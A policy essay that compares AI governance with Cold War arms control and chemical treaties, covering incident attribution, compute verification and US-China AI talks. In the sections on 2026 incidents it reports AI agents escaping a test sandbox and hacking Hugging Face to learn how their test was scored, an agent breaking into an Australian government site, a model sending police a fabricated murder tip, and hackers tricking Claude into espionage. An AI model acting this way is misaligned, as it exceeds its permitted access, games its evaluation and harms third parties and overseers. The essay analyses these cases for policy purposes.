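Governments have bound private industries by treaty before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 parties, bans chemical weapons and covers civilian companies that handle ingredients for them. Each government must pass laws that apply the ban to everyone on its territory. Companies report what they make to their government, which passes the reports to an international organisation in The Hague, whose inspectors can then visit the plants.

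The rules for each chemical depend on how dangerous it is and how much of it a plant makes. Phosgene was used as a poison gas in the First World War, but companies now use it to make plastics. A plant that produces more than 30 tonnes a year has to declare it, and one that produces more than 200 tonnes can be inspected at five days' notice. A limit on AI training could work similarly, with companies declaring training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power and admitting inspectors for runs above a higher threshold.

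American chemical companies helped design the inspections and lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention. They wanted to avoid any association with poison gas, and they would have lost export sales if the United States had stayed out, because members restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, but attached 28 conditions. One bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis, which reflects the same fear of losing secrets that troubled negotiators in missile talks.

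The main weakness of this precedent is that chemical companies were not making money from nerve gas. They accepted paperwork and inspections to protect the rest of their business, whereas a limit on training more capable models would restrict the product AI companies are competing to sell. The ozone treaty is a closer match, but DuPont could expect to sell substitutes for CFCs, and AI companies have no obvious substitute for a more capable model.

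AI may still be easier to regulate than its private ownership suggests, because so few companies are important to frontier AI. The chemical treaty covers thousands of plants, while only six companies signed the White House Accord. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

An agreement that every developer must keep is much more likely to hold when there are few developers. Suppose each developer independently has a 95% chance of complying. The chance that all of them comply is 90% with two developers, 74% with six and 8% with fifty. Real companies watch one another, so one defection would probably lead to more, which also makes a small group safer than a large one.

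The advantage may not last. Chinese companies are developing their own chips to get around American controls, and each improvement in training methods lets more developers reach a given level of ability. Chip controls are also much better at restricting the training of a new frontier model, which takes thousands of chips in one place, than the use of an open-weight model, which takes far fewer.

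## Whether the harm and the culprit would be clear

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both knew what had happened in Cuba, who had done it and what would undo it. In the AI incidents of 2026, the victims depended on the developers to tell them some or all of this, and in two cases that took more than two months. Governments that can't establish such facts themselves will find it harder to agree on a response.

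### The photographs of October 1962

The U-2 that flew over western Cuba on 14 October took 928 photographs in about six minutes. The next day, analysts in Washington recognised medium-range missiles in them by measuring the shapes on the film and comparing them with pictures of Moscow parades and with technical manuals that a Soviet officer, Oleg Penkovsky, had passed to the West. Robert Kennedy later wrote that the pictures looked to him like someone clearing a field for a farm. Only experts could see clearly what the photographs showed, so the president had to trust his analysts.

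Other governments had a reason to doubt the American evidence of missiles in Cuba. In April 1961 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had shown the UN a photograph of a bomber that he said a Cuban defector had flown. The CIA had painted Cuban markings on one of its own planes and had not told him. On 25 October 1962 Stevenson asked the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, whether there were missiles in Cuba, and said he would wait for an answer "until hell freezes over". Zorin replied that he was not in an American courtroom. Stevenson's aides then put enlarged photographs on easels, some showing the same place before and after construction began, and Zorin responded by bringing up the faked bomber from 1961.

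The argument ended three days later, when Khrushchev announced that he would remove the missiles. New photographs also confirmed that Soviet crews were dismantling the bases, as Kennedy told Americans on 2 November.

The first missiles had arrived in Cuba in September, but American officials restricted flights over the island for fear of losing a plane, so nobody photographed the missiles for about a month. The photographs never revealed the nuclear warheads. Still, the United States had obtained its evidence without Moscow's help, and that evidence was enough for the two leaders to bargain.

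Photographs might be less convincing today, because someone in Zorin's position could say that AI had made them. AI can also mislead intelligence analysts. According to Chinese state television, CNN reported in September 2026 that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer checked again and found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

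### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. An intruder was active in its internal systems from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. The company's own monitoring caught the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent had reached some internal data and credentials, and that Hugging Face had told law enforcement. The company did not know which model the agent ran on. Someone might have tricked a commercial model into helping, or used an open-weight one.

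Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got out of that environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers to the test.

The world therefore knew the culprit 12 days after the break-in began, whereas Britain and the United States took almost eight months to accuse Russia of NotPetya. But that speed depended on OpenAI coming forward, and the details remained in dispute. OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had learned of it. As of 24 July, neither company had disclosed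 the exact date of the attack (Fortune, 2026).

The explanation of the motive changed too. OpenAI first thought the models were fixated on solving the test. In August, METR, an independent evaluator brought in by OpenAI, concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI's later technical report also describes earlier warning signs, including agents using software in May to communicate with one another in ways nobody had expected.

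Hugging Face did not treat OpenAI as an enemy. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", though The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that Hugging Face's complaint to law enforcement might still stand. One employee told Fortune that the agent had only simulated its most destructive commands. OpenAI had also given the company access to its restricted security tools, so Hugging Face had some reason to be lenient. But in November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

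To repair this particular breach, Hugging Face closed the security hole and replaced its credentials, and OpenAI deactivated the most capable model involved. But OpenAI expected such incidents to become more common as more models learned to hack. No single step would end that danger the way removing the missiles ended the danger in Cuba.

### What only the developer knew

Three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without anyone noticing. OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in Victoria. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agent could not find the figures, so it broke into a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It copied internal files and login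 details and left some of its own files behind. OpenAI's models also accessed the sites of three other government bodies without permission that month. OpenAI said its models took no records about individual patients or crimes.

Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) gives much of the timeline. The agent got in on 18 June. OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August, during a review of old training runs prompted by what had happened at Hugging Face. It emailed a public mailbox on 10 September, and the agency that runs the site told the national cyber security centre on 15 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, heard the following weekend and told the public on 24 September, 98 days after the intrusion.

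For about eight of those 14 weeks, nobody knew about the breach, and for almost four more, OpenAI knew but had not told Australia. The Australian government knew for the last two weeks, and emails and texts later revealed further delays there, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A duty to report faster would therefore have saved a few weeks at most. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice on 24 July about the lessons of Hugging Face, it did not know that an agent from the same company had been inside an Australian government site five weeks earlier.

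Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and sought advice on whether anyone had committed a crime. OpenAI apologised, and on 6 October its strategy chief appeared before Australian lawmakers and conceded that the company had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

Anthropic also went through its own records. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude models ran commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms or got around restrictions on data. Some involved federal, state or local government sites. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact",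 notified the agencies and briefed the White House, which then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

Details of one case became public because the Philadelphia police described it. On 18 July a Claude model that Anthropic was testing on randomly chosen websites invented an eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder and submitted it through the police's tip form. The email alerting the police to the tip went to spam. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its logs on 28 September. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), but the company had not known about it for most of that time.

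Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot check how small the impact was. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, made a similar complaint about the Hugging Face case, telling SBS News that the public was relying on "the goodwill of OpenAI" to learn what was happening.

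### The spies who used Claude

The clearest accusation against a state came from a company, Anthropic, which reported in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude to spy on about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers had persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive work for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The hackers succeeded in a few cases. Claude sometimes claimed to have stolen credentials that did not work.

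Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, banned the accounts and warned the targets, then disclosed the campaign publicly about two months later. It had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Chinese officials denied involvement and said China opposed hacking.

Anthropic could see what the hackers had typed, which most victims of espionage cannot. But it published few of the technical traces that other security firms use to check such claims, and several researchers complained that they had to take the attribution on trust. China's government had even less reason to accept it, because Anthropic is an American company that had publicly supported restricting chip exports to China. The Soviet Union eventually confirmed the charge against it by removing its missiles from Cuba, but nothing comparable confirmed Anthropic's charge.

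| Event | Who noticed | When the public learned of it | Who got the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in Cuba, 1962 | American photo analysts | Eight days after the first photographs | The Soviet government, which removed them |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Anthropic | About two months after detection | A Chinese state-backed group; China denied it |
| Medicare statistics site, June 2026 | OpenAI | 98 days after the intrusion | OpenAI, which apologised |
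| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Within a week; the culprit five days later | OpenAI, which came forward |
| False murder tip, July 2026 | Anthropic | 83 days after the tip | Anthropic |

No victim in the four AI cases discovered both the harm and the culprit by itself. Even Hugging Face, an AI company with good monitoring, needed OpenAI to tell it whose agent it had caught.

### The model, the developer, the user or a state

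After an AI incident, people can blame the model, the company that developed it, the person using it, or a government behind that person, and whom they blame largely determines what happens next.

| Whom people blame | Response | Who carries it out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Repair: retrain, restrict or switch it off | The developer | Other models may have the same fault |
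| The developer | Liability: damages, fines or new rules | Courts and regulators | The victim may be in another country |
| The user | Policing: bans, arrests and prosecutions | The developer and police | The user may be anonymous or out of reach |
| A state | Diplomacy: protests, sanctions or negotiations | Governments | The state can deny it |

People tried all four in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI said the models had become too focused on a test, which is a fault to repair. California chose liability. Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew that no criminal was behind the intruder. At Albanese's press conference in New York, a journalist asked whether a state was behind the Australian intrusion, although Albanese had just explained that OpenAI's research team had set the agent to work.

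The law fits some of these choices badly. Under Australia's criminal code, a person commits the basic offence of unauthorised access only if they intend the access and know it is not allowed. The researchers who asked about skin medicines apparently did not intend the access, and the agent is not a person. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent "scaled the fence" although nobody had asked it to (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). The law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how criminal and privacy law might apply when an AI gains unauthorised access.

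Diplomacy is the only one of the four responses that necessarily involves a rival government, and it usually begins with an accusation. A country could respond vigorously to a serious incident, with lawsuits, arrests and new safety rules, without needing to negotiate. This may be the most important difference from 1962, when no company was responsible and Kennedy could blame only the Soviet government.

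### How a rival might read an accident

Australia is an American ally, and its leaders quickly accepted that the intrusion was an accident. China's leaders would probably be more suspicious if an American AI agent broke into one of their ministries, because American intelligence agencies do hack Chinese computers and could falsely claim that an AI did it by mistake.

A rough calculation with made-up numbers shows how little a denial would help. Suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington ordered the intrusion. The company then calls it an accident, as it would in 95% of real accidents and 80% of ordered operations. Beijing should lower its estimate only to 46%, because the company would probably say this in either case. Now suppose that investigators whom Beijing trusts examine the company's logs and conclude that the intrusion was an accident. If they would reach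 that conclusion in 90% of real accidents but only 10% of ordered operations, Beijing should lower its estimate from 46% to about 9%.

OpenAI opened its records to two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, but it chose both, and both are American. The Soviet government could have checked Stevenson's photographs against reports from its own officers in Cuba, but the Chinese government would have no similar way to check an American company's logs.

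### Harm that arrives slowly

All of these incidents happened suddenly, on a specific date. AI could also cause serious harm gradually, and lost jobs are the most familiar example. If a million Americans lost their jobs to AI over five years, that would add about 17,000 layoffs a month to the roughly 1.7 million that happen anyway. Some of the loss would not show up as layoffs, because companies would hire fewer people instead.

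Economists have to infer such harm from statistics, and they can disagree about the result. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records to show that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. A few weeks later, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the labour market as a whole. Both findings could be right, since young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce.

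Slow harm can still lead to agreements once someone measures it convincingly. Fallout and ozone loss both built up over years, and measurements of fallout in baby teeth and of ozone over Antarctica gave campaigners definite evidence. But both harms also crossed borders, since fallout from Soviet tests landed on Americans and any country's CFCs damaged everyone's ozone layer. Job losses from AI come from thousands of separate decisions by employers, mostly within one country, and a government may think that automating faster than its rivals makes its country richer. That government would have good reason to retrain or compensate its own workers, but much less reason to negotiate with China or the United States.

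### When uncertain blame could help

Unclear blame might make cooperation easier. If nobody intended an accident, governments have no enemy to punish and can concentrate on preventing the next one. In the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev had to retreat publicly, and some Soviet officials concluded that they needed more missiles. A government whose AI caused an accident could accept new rules without comparable humiliation.

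The aftermath of the 2026 incidents gives this argument some support. Five days after calling the intrusion unacceptable, Albanese described OpenAI as "very constructive" and said that Australia needed "to work this through", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). However, Australia hopes to attract AI companies' data centres, which gives its government a reason to be forgiving. In October, Chinese state television presented the Australian and Hugging Face cases as part of a danger that China and the United States should manage together, though the same broadcast accused Washington of trying to keep a technological monopoly.

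Under international rules, countries investigate air accidents to prevent future ones, not to apportion blame, partly because pilots and engineers speak more freely if they don't expect punishment. Investigators still work out the cause in great detail, using flight recorders and wreckage. But when governments dispute the cause itself, as they did over the origins of COVID-19, each can pick the explanation that blames its rival.

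Korean Air Lines Flight 007 suggests that governments can sometimes agree on a rule before they agree on the facts. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down the airliner after it strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. Moscow at first denied knowing what had happened to the plane, then said the plane had been spying, and hid the flight recorders until 1992. Yet in May 1984 the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization, including the Soviet Union, unanimously adopted a treaty amendment against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. Governments gave up little by adopting it, because it confirmed a principle that most of them already accepted.

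Developers who expect leniency after an accident also have less reason to spend money on containment, and a government could exploit that leniency by disguising an attack as a malfunction. Aviation limits both problems by letting investigators examine the evidence themselves.

With AI, that evidence is mostly in the developer's logs. If the agent that broke into Hugging Face had run on an open-weight model on somebody's private computers, no developer would have had logs to search, and quite possibly nobody would have come forward. Hugging Face would have known that an AI had broken in, but each government could have blamed whichever suspect it chose.

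## Which measures were ready to sign, then and now

On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before a U-2 photographed the missiles in Cuba, American and British diplomats in Geneva presented a draft treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Soviet Union rejected it, then signed a very similar treaty less than a year later. The idea of a hotline also predated the crisis. Most of the AI measures that governments could sign at the end of 2026 would not need checking. More ambitious limits have been proposed, but many of the tools for enforcing them do not work well enough yet.

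### Five years of arguing about earthquakes

A nuclear explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. An explosion deep underground may produce only a tremor, and the Soviet Union had many earthquakes. In July 1958 scientists from eight countries, including both superpowers, met in Geneva to work out how well instruments could tell underground explosions from earthquakes.

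Within two months the scientists had designed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land and about ten at sea. The Americans had wanted 650 posts and the Soviets 100 to 110. The scientists expected the network to detect explosions in the air down to 1 kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons, less than half the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They did not settle who would staff the posts, or when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

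Treaty talks opened on 31 October 1958, and the three nuclear powers stopped testing within days. Their moratorium lasted almost three years, although nobody had built the monitoring network. Meanwhile, the technical case for a treaty weakened as new data from American underground tests suggested that the network could reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, though Soviet negotiators suspected the data were a trick.

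In 1959 researchers at the Livermore weapons laboratory and RAND raised a further problem, that a country could disguise a test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong tremor. In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out first and pushes more gently on the walls. They calculated that a 300-kiloton explosion could look like one of 1 kiloton. In 1966 the United States tried the method with a very small bomb in a Mississippi salt cavity, and the signal shrank by a factor of about 70. But a country hiding a large bomb test this way would have to dig an enormous hole in secret.

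Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of these debates, describes how both sides used the uncertainty. Opponents of a ban assumed that such a cavity would be easy to dig and hide, and treated any chance of cheating as reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and what a cheat would lose if caught. Physics could not settle their disagreement over how much risk was acceptable.

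Even so, the two sides came close in 1960. Dwight Eisenhower proposed banning every test that the network could detect, including underground tests that caused tremors above magnitude 4.75, with about 20 inspections a year. Moscow accepted most of this on the condition that everyone also stopped smaller underground tests for four or five years. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered about one year. The leaders were due to meet in Paris in May, but on 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union, and the summit collapsed. Most of the terms were ready, but the confrontation made agreement harder.

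### Three inspections or seven

Macmillan had suggested in 1959 that each side accept a fixed number of inspections a year. The Americans first asked for about 20, then lowered this to eight to ten after the missile crisis and to seven in February 1963. Kennedy would have accepted six but never made this clear to Moscow. Khrushchev offered two or three, which he thought was a large concession, and complained to his son about the Americans: "hold out a finger to them—they chop off your whole hand".

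A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made matters worse. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet official that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy replied that the only numbers Dean had mentioned were eight to ten.

Daley points out that neither three nor seven came from a seismologist. To see how much the difference might have mattered, suppose the Soviet Union hides five tests among the tremors that instruments can't identify, and inspectors choose at random which tremors to investigate. The table gives their chance of picking at least one of the tests, assuming they would recognise it on arrival.

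| Unidentified tremors in a year | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20% | 42% |
| 20 | 60% | 92% |

Four more inspections would have helped a good deal, but better seismometers would have helped more. Three inspections among 20 doubtful tremors cover a larger share than seven among 70. In practice, inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, which would have improved their odds of finding a test. But an American panel had warned that even inspectors at the site might struggle to prove that a test had taken place.

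Dropping underground tests from the treaty made the argument over inspections unnecessary. American aircraft and listening stations could detect explosions in the air and under water without entering Soviet territory. Tests in space were harder to detect. The experts of 1958 had considered detection there impractical, and the United States launched its first satellites for the purpose a week after the treaty took effect. Kennedy accepted that gap because a secret test in deep space would have been difficult and expensive.

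Poor detection of underground tests blocked a complete test ban in 1963, but seismologists eventually solved much of that problem. An international group of experts spent two decades testing methods that went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, and Baker describes a network of about 300 sensor stations that now monitors for explosions. Good detection was not enough to bring the treaty into force, because nine countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, China and Russia, still have not ratified it.

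### Teleprinters and paper tape

Several people had proposed a hotline before October 1962, including Thomas Schelling, State Department policy planning chief Gerard Smith, and *Parade* editor Jess Gorkin, who pressed the idea on Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Khrushchev in person. Officials in the State Department, the American military and the Kremlin objected, and no hotline was set up. The slow messages during the missile crisis gave supporters a much better argument.

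The design needed no new technology. Each side supplied the other with teleprinters that typed its own alphabet. The planners preferred text because leaders talking through interpreters might misunderstand each other or speak too hastily. To keep the messages secret, the two governments used a commercially available Norwegian machine that scrambled text with a paper tape of random characters. Each government delivered tapes to the other through its embassy. They used each tape only once, which made the system very secure, and neither side had to reveal its own codes. The link was working by 30 August 1963, ten weeks after the signing.

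The hotline and the test ban were both old proposals, and both let the two governments cooperate without revealing military secrets. Many other agreements fail because they would require such disclosure.

### What Washington and Beijing could sign

The table sets out five kinds of AI agreement, roughly in order of how close they are to use.

| Measure | What the other side could check | Access it would need | State of readiness in late 2026 |
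|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Nothing | None | Agreed between the United States and China |
| Human decision on nuclear use | Nothing | None, unless someone wanted proof | Joint statement in 2024 |
| Shared testing practice | Whether a model has a dangerous ability | None to compare methods; protected access to the model to confirm results | Methods exist; secure confirmation is unproven |
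| Reporting of large computing clusters | How many chips a country has, and where | Satellites, sales records and visits | Visits could begin now; remote checks need better chips |
| Checks on training runs | What the chips are doing | Devices inside data centres, or help from staff | Mostly still research |

A channel for reporting incidents is the modern equivalent of the teleprinters. When the United States and China agreed on one in September 2026, they also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the presidents met. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but the leaders did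 adopt the part that officials had prepared.

A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons is just as easy to make. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can verify this from outside, and no nuclear power would let a rival examine the software in its command system. If the statement works, it is because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its behalf.

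American and Chinese scientists could compare methods for measuring whether a model helps people make biological weapons, although some of the best test questions would be dangerous to share. Relying on each other's test results would be harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a verifier must be sure the developer tested the same model it uses, and that neither side should learn the other's secrets. Some chips already have a protected area that can run only code both parties approve, while hiding the model from the tester and the questions from the developer. But Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined government, and they thought the tests were too immature to establish many of the properties that matter.

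### Finding the chips

Reporting of large clusters is promising because frontier AI takes so much hardware and power. The Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in 2025, draws about 700 watts. Ten thousand of them need about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling, and a site that size has substations and waste heat that satellites can see. Hundreds of thousands need as much power as a small city.

Satellites will not find small clusters. The strictest proposals would require governments to report any cluster with more than 16 H100s, which draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car uses. To find clusters that small, governments would have to follow sales records from the few companies that make advanced chips, and smuggling has already left gaps in those records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis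 and colleagues, 2025) estimates that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if governments let them in. Engineers would prefer chips that report their own location. A chip could exchange signals with servers in known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracts it can make another machine answer in the chip's place.

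Governments might object to revealing where their data centres are, but Baker notes that nearly every country has disclosed the locations of its nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### Checking a training run

An inspector who knows where the chips are may still not know what they are being used for. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier has to confirm that declared models came from the declared training, that test results are genuine, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

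Baker and colleagues describe six ways to gather evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. These human methods need little new technology and could start soon, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

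The sensor method works like an audit. An operator declares everything its chips have done, and inspectors rerun a sample of that work on computers both sides trust. They then add up the declared work and compare the total with the electricity the site used. A large amount of unexplained electricity use might come from a secret training run.

Small errors add up, though. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed, and the audit could miss 5% of their activity. The missed 5% comes to about 5 × 10²³ operations a month. If the agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the operator could hide a forbidden run in two months. If the limit is 10²⁶, the figure in Biden's old reporting rule, hiding one would take about 16 years. A higher limit is much easier to verify, but it allows much more powerful systems.

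One of the cheaper ideas is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could serve customers but could not efficiently combine to train a frontier model. Inspectors would need to see the cables but could leave the code hidden, much as the scanner that measured Soviet missiles inside closed canisters checked one physical fact without revealing the rest.

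Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart reviewed in 2024 needed years of development. They thought engineers could design and test one promising device, a tamper-proof processor attached to existing chips, in under two years. In August 2026 Daley reported progress on measuring how much secret information such checks leak, but only for six narrow tasks. He still considered it a conjecture that anyone could separate evidence of compliance from the secrets when the adversary is a state.

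### Treaties already on paper

Negotiators of an AI treaty would have existing drafts to work from. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed draft is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone.

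The draft has fifteen articles. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Clusters of more than 16 H100s would have to move to monitored sites. The threshold for clusters is so low because 16 H100s would need roughly five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A council led by the United States and China would run the system. A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

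The draft also shows how much a serious ban would require. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about four times the computing power the draft would permit. Scher and colleagues would restrict research too, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little more than four years, a training run of 10²² operations, which would need no approval, could match what a run of 10²⁴ achieves today. If a country broke the rules and sanctions failed, other countries could sabotage or bomb its data centres.

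The withdrawal clause uses nearly the same words as the 1963 test ban, which lets a country leave if "extraordinary events" jeopardise its supreme interests. But a departing state would have to give a year's notice instead of three months, and give up or disable its large clusters before leaving. A government that had decided to leave seems unlikely to agree to that.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They sketch a gradual route that starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders and early research on verification. In the second stage, the two countries would set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and notify each other of major training runs. This stage is the part of their plan closest to the partial draft of August 1962, because it leaves the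 hardest checks until later.

### The part that outsiders can see

In 1963 negotiators found a category of nuclear tests that each side could monitor from its own territory. Outsiders can also monitor parts of the AI industry. They can see very large data centres and the power lines that feed them, trace much of the output of a few chipmakers, and test any model that a company releases to the public. An agreement limited to these parts would need few inspectors and could be ready quickly.

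It would leave out most of what worries people about AI. Outsiders can't see models that a company uses only internally, research on better algorithms, or the work done inside a declared data centre. Developers would also have an incentive to shift their work into these areas, much as the weapons laboratories moved their tests underground. Some of that shift would happen anyway because, as Daley notes, reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more computing power when they answer a question, with no new training run to declare.

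Atmospheric nuclear tests were the easiest to detect and also produced the fallout that frightened the public, so banning them removed a real harm even though weapons development continued. The easy part of an AI agreement, reporting the locations of large data centres, would not remove a comparable harm. A data centre does not harm people elsewhere just by existing, and reporting its location would give a rival useful information without making the models inside it any safer.

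Fast detection also matters more for AI than it did for nuclear tests. A country that detected an illegal test from its debris a week later had lost little, because one explosion rarely changed the military balance. If inspectors discover a forbidden model after its developer has trained and copied it, they are probably too late. An AI agreement would therefore need checks that work during training, and most of these require access to the data centre.

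Governments could limit the size or number of data centres, which are visible from outside, much as the SALT agreement of 1972 limited missile silos that satellites could photograph. Inspectors would not need to know what each chip was doing. But the same data centres also run the AI services that more than a billion people use, so a cap would restrict those services as well as dangerous training. American technology companies have also committed trillions of dollars to building more data centres.

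## What AI shocks have produced so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release alarmed many of the people who knew the technology best, although it injured nobody. In March 2023 thousands signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That November the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

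The first AI shock led governments to agree, within a year, on a description of the danger. The declaration says that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Its signatories promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies, but they accepted no limits or checks, and the text is not binding. The summit's most lasting product was the International AI Safety Report, which the governments commissioned there.

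### Talks from Geneva to Beijing

Two weeks after Bletchley, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

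In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi did agree on one sentence, which affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months beforehand. The Biden administration had forbidden its own agencies to hand such decisions to AI a month earlier, so the statement required no change in US policy. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* cites the statement as evidence that both countries want to avoid an accidental war. They probably do, but a promise to continue what they were already doing is weak evidence of how much they would give up to avoid one.

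Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of the talks on AI safety during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The prospect of that insight is a good reason for the American government to attend, but it also encourages the Chinese government to say little.

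### What each government said in Washington

Reuters reported on 4 September that officials were preparing a meeting for the middle of the month, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue between the two countries, ignoring the earlier talks in Geneva, and said it had taken place within their regular trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

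Xi visited Washington later that week. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. The two countries would meet again by November and set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China confirmed the channel the next day, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The Chinese account of the presidents' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, said that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and that "AI must be kept under human control".

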